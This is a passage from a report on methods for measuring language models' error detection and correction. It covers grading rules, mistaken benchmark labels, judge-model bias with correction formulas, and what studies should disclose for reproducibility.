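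Removing wrong-reason reports also changes the correction rate. Suppose a model reports an error in 60 of 100 faulty documents and gives the right fact in 48 of those 60. If 6 of the other 12 reports point to a correct sentence, removing them lowers the detection rate from 60% to 54%. It also raises the correction rate over detected errors from 80% to 89%, although the model has corrected no more errors. The share of all errors both detected and corrected stays at 48%.

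A model can give the right reason for an objection by luck. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly objected to 42 of the 48 faulty answers because the standard they cited had been replaced. But it also wrongly objected to the date in 43 of the 48 matched correct answers, which cited the old standard before its replacement existed. The faulty answers alone would not have shown that it was objecting to old standards regardless of the date.

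Shah and colleagues also gave the models a record of which standards had been replaced, after deleting half of its entries. The table shows how many of the 24 faults with deleted entries each model caught.

| Model | Texts only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
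| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

These models followed a faulty record, while most of Lee and colleagues' judges overrode a false reference. Familiarity may explain the difference, since many models can name Mowgli's enemy but few may be able to say which technical standard replaced which, though neither study tested this. The warning also made GPT-5.5 raise more false alarms about updated standards, from none with the unlabeled record to 8 in 48.

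### Errors in the labels

The labels that graders rely on can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which people had labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases where the models and the label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

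| Who disagreed with the label | QAGS-C labels overturned | SummEval labels overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Only Gemini | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

The 22 overturned labels in QAGS-C are 9.4% of the collection. Of the 100 labels overturned across both collections, 72 were "consistent" labels on faulty summaries, so correct reports of those errors would have counted as false alarms. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

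But the procedure favored the models. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, saw the models' explanations before deciding and used their own definitions of hallucination. If they could not agree, the models' verdicts counted as two of five votes. They never reviewed summaries on which both models agreed with the label, so errors that everyone missed remain. A fairer check would hide the models' verdicts and include a random sample of the undisputed cases.

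Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found an even larger effect in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The first annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections of text. GPT-5's reports of error had a precision of 2% when measured against the sections on which the annotators all agreed. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections, and the precision of the same reports rose to 90%. An individual first annotator had caught only 21% of the errors by the experts' standard. The 90% figure is probably too high, because GPT-5's reports helped determine which sections the experts reviewed, and the experts saw its comments. Pairs of experts who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time.

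### What to disclose about grading

Researchers can estimate how far a judge distorts a detection rate by having people grade a sample of the same responses. Let q₁ be the share of real detections that the judge credits, and q₀ the share of non-detections that it correctly rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation, here written for detection:

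measured rate = true rate × q₁ + (1 − true rate) × (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. A model that detected no errors would score 30% with this judge, and one that detected 10% would score 36%. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the second model, that is 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 10%. The denominator is zero for a judge that does no better than chance, and when it is close to zero, small errors in q₀ and q₁ cause large errors in the result. The denominator can also differ between tested models. On biology questions, Fiedler found values of 0.09 for Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for its verdicts on Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction based on one model's responses can therefore reverse a comparison with another model.

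A high rate of agreement with people is not enough to validate a judge. If only 7 of 100 responses report an error, a judge that never credits a detection agrees with people 93% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, and warns that a judge can give the same verdicts each time and still be biased.

For another team to reproduce a detection or correction rate, the report should include:

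- the rules for hedges, silent corrections, refusals and reports that name the wrong error
- the exact search strings, or the judge's full prompt, settings and model version
- what the judge saw, including whether it had the document, the planted error, the right answer and the tested model's reasoning
- the counts behind each rate, including unreadable responses and how the grader treated them
- human grades for a sample of each tested model's responses, with q₁, q₀ and margins of error, and a statement of whether the published rate is raw or corrected
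- who labeled the documents, how many labels changed on review, and whether the reviewers saw any model's verdict
- the raw responses and the grading code

If a study publishes its raw responses, other researchers can grade them by a different rule without running the models again. Shah and colleagues published every response, along with the model version and an identifier for the exact code. But the service that ran three of their four models did not disclose its sampling settings, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly. When Shah and colleagues resent some of the requests, at most 12 of any model's 1,152 scores changed.
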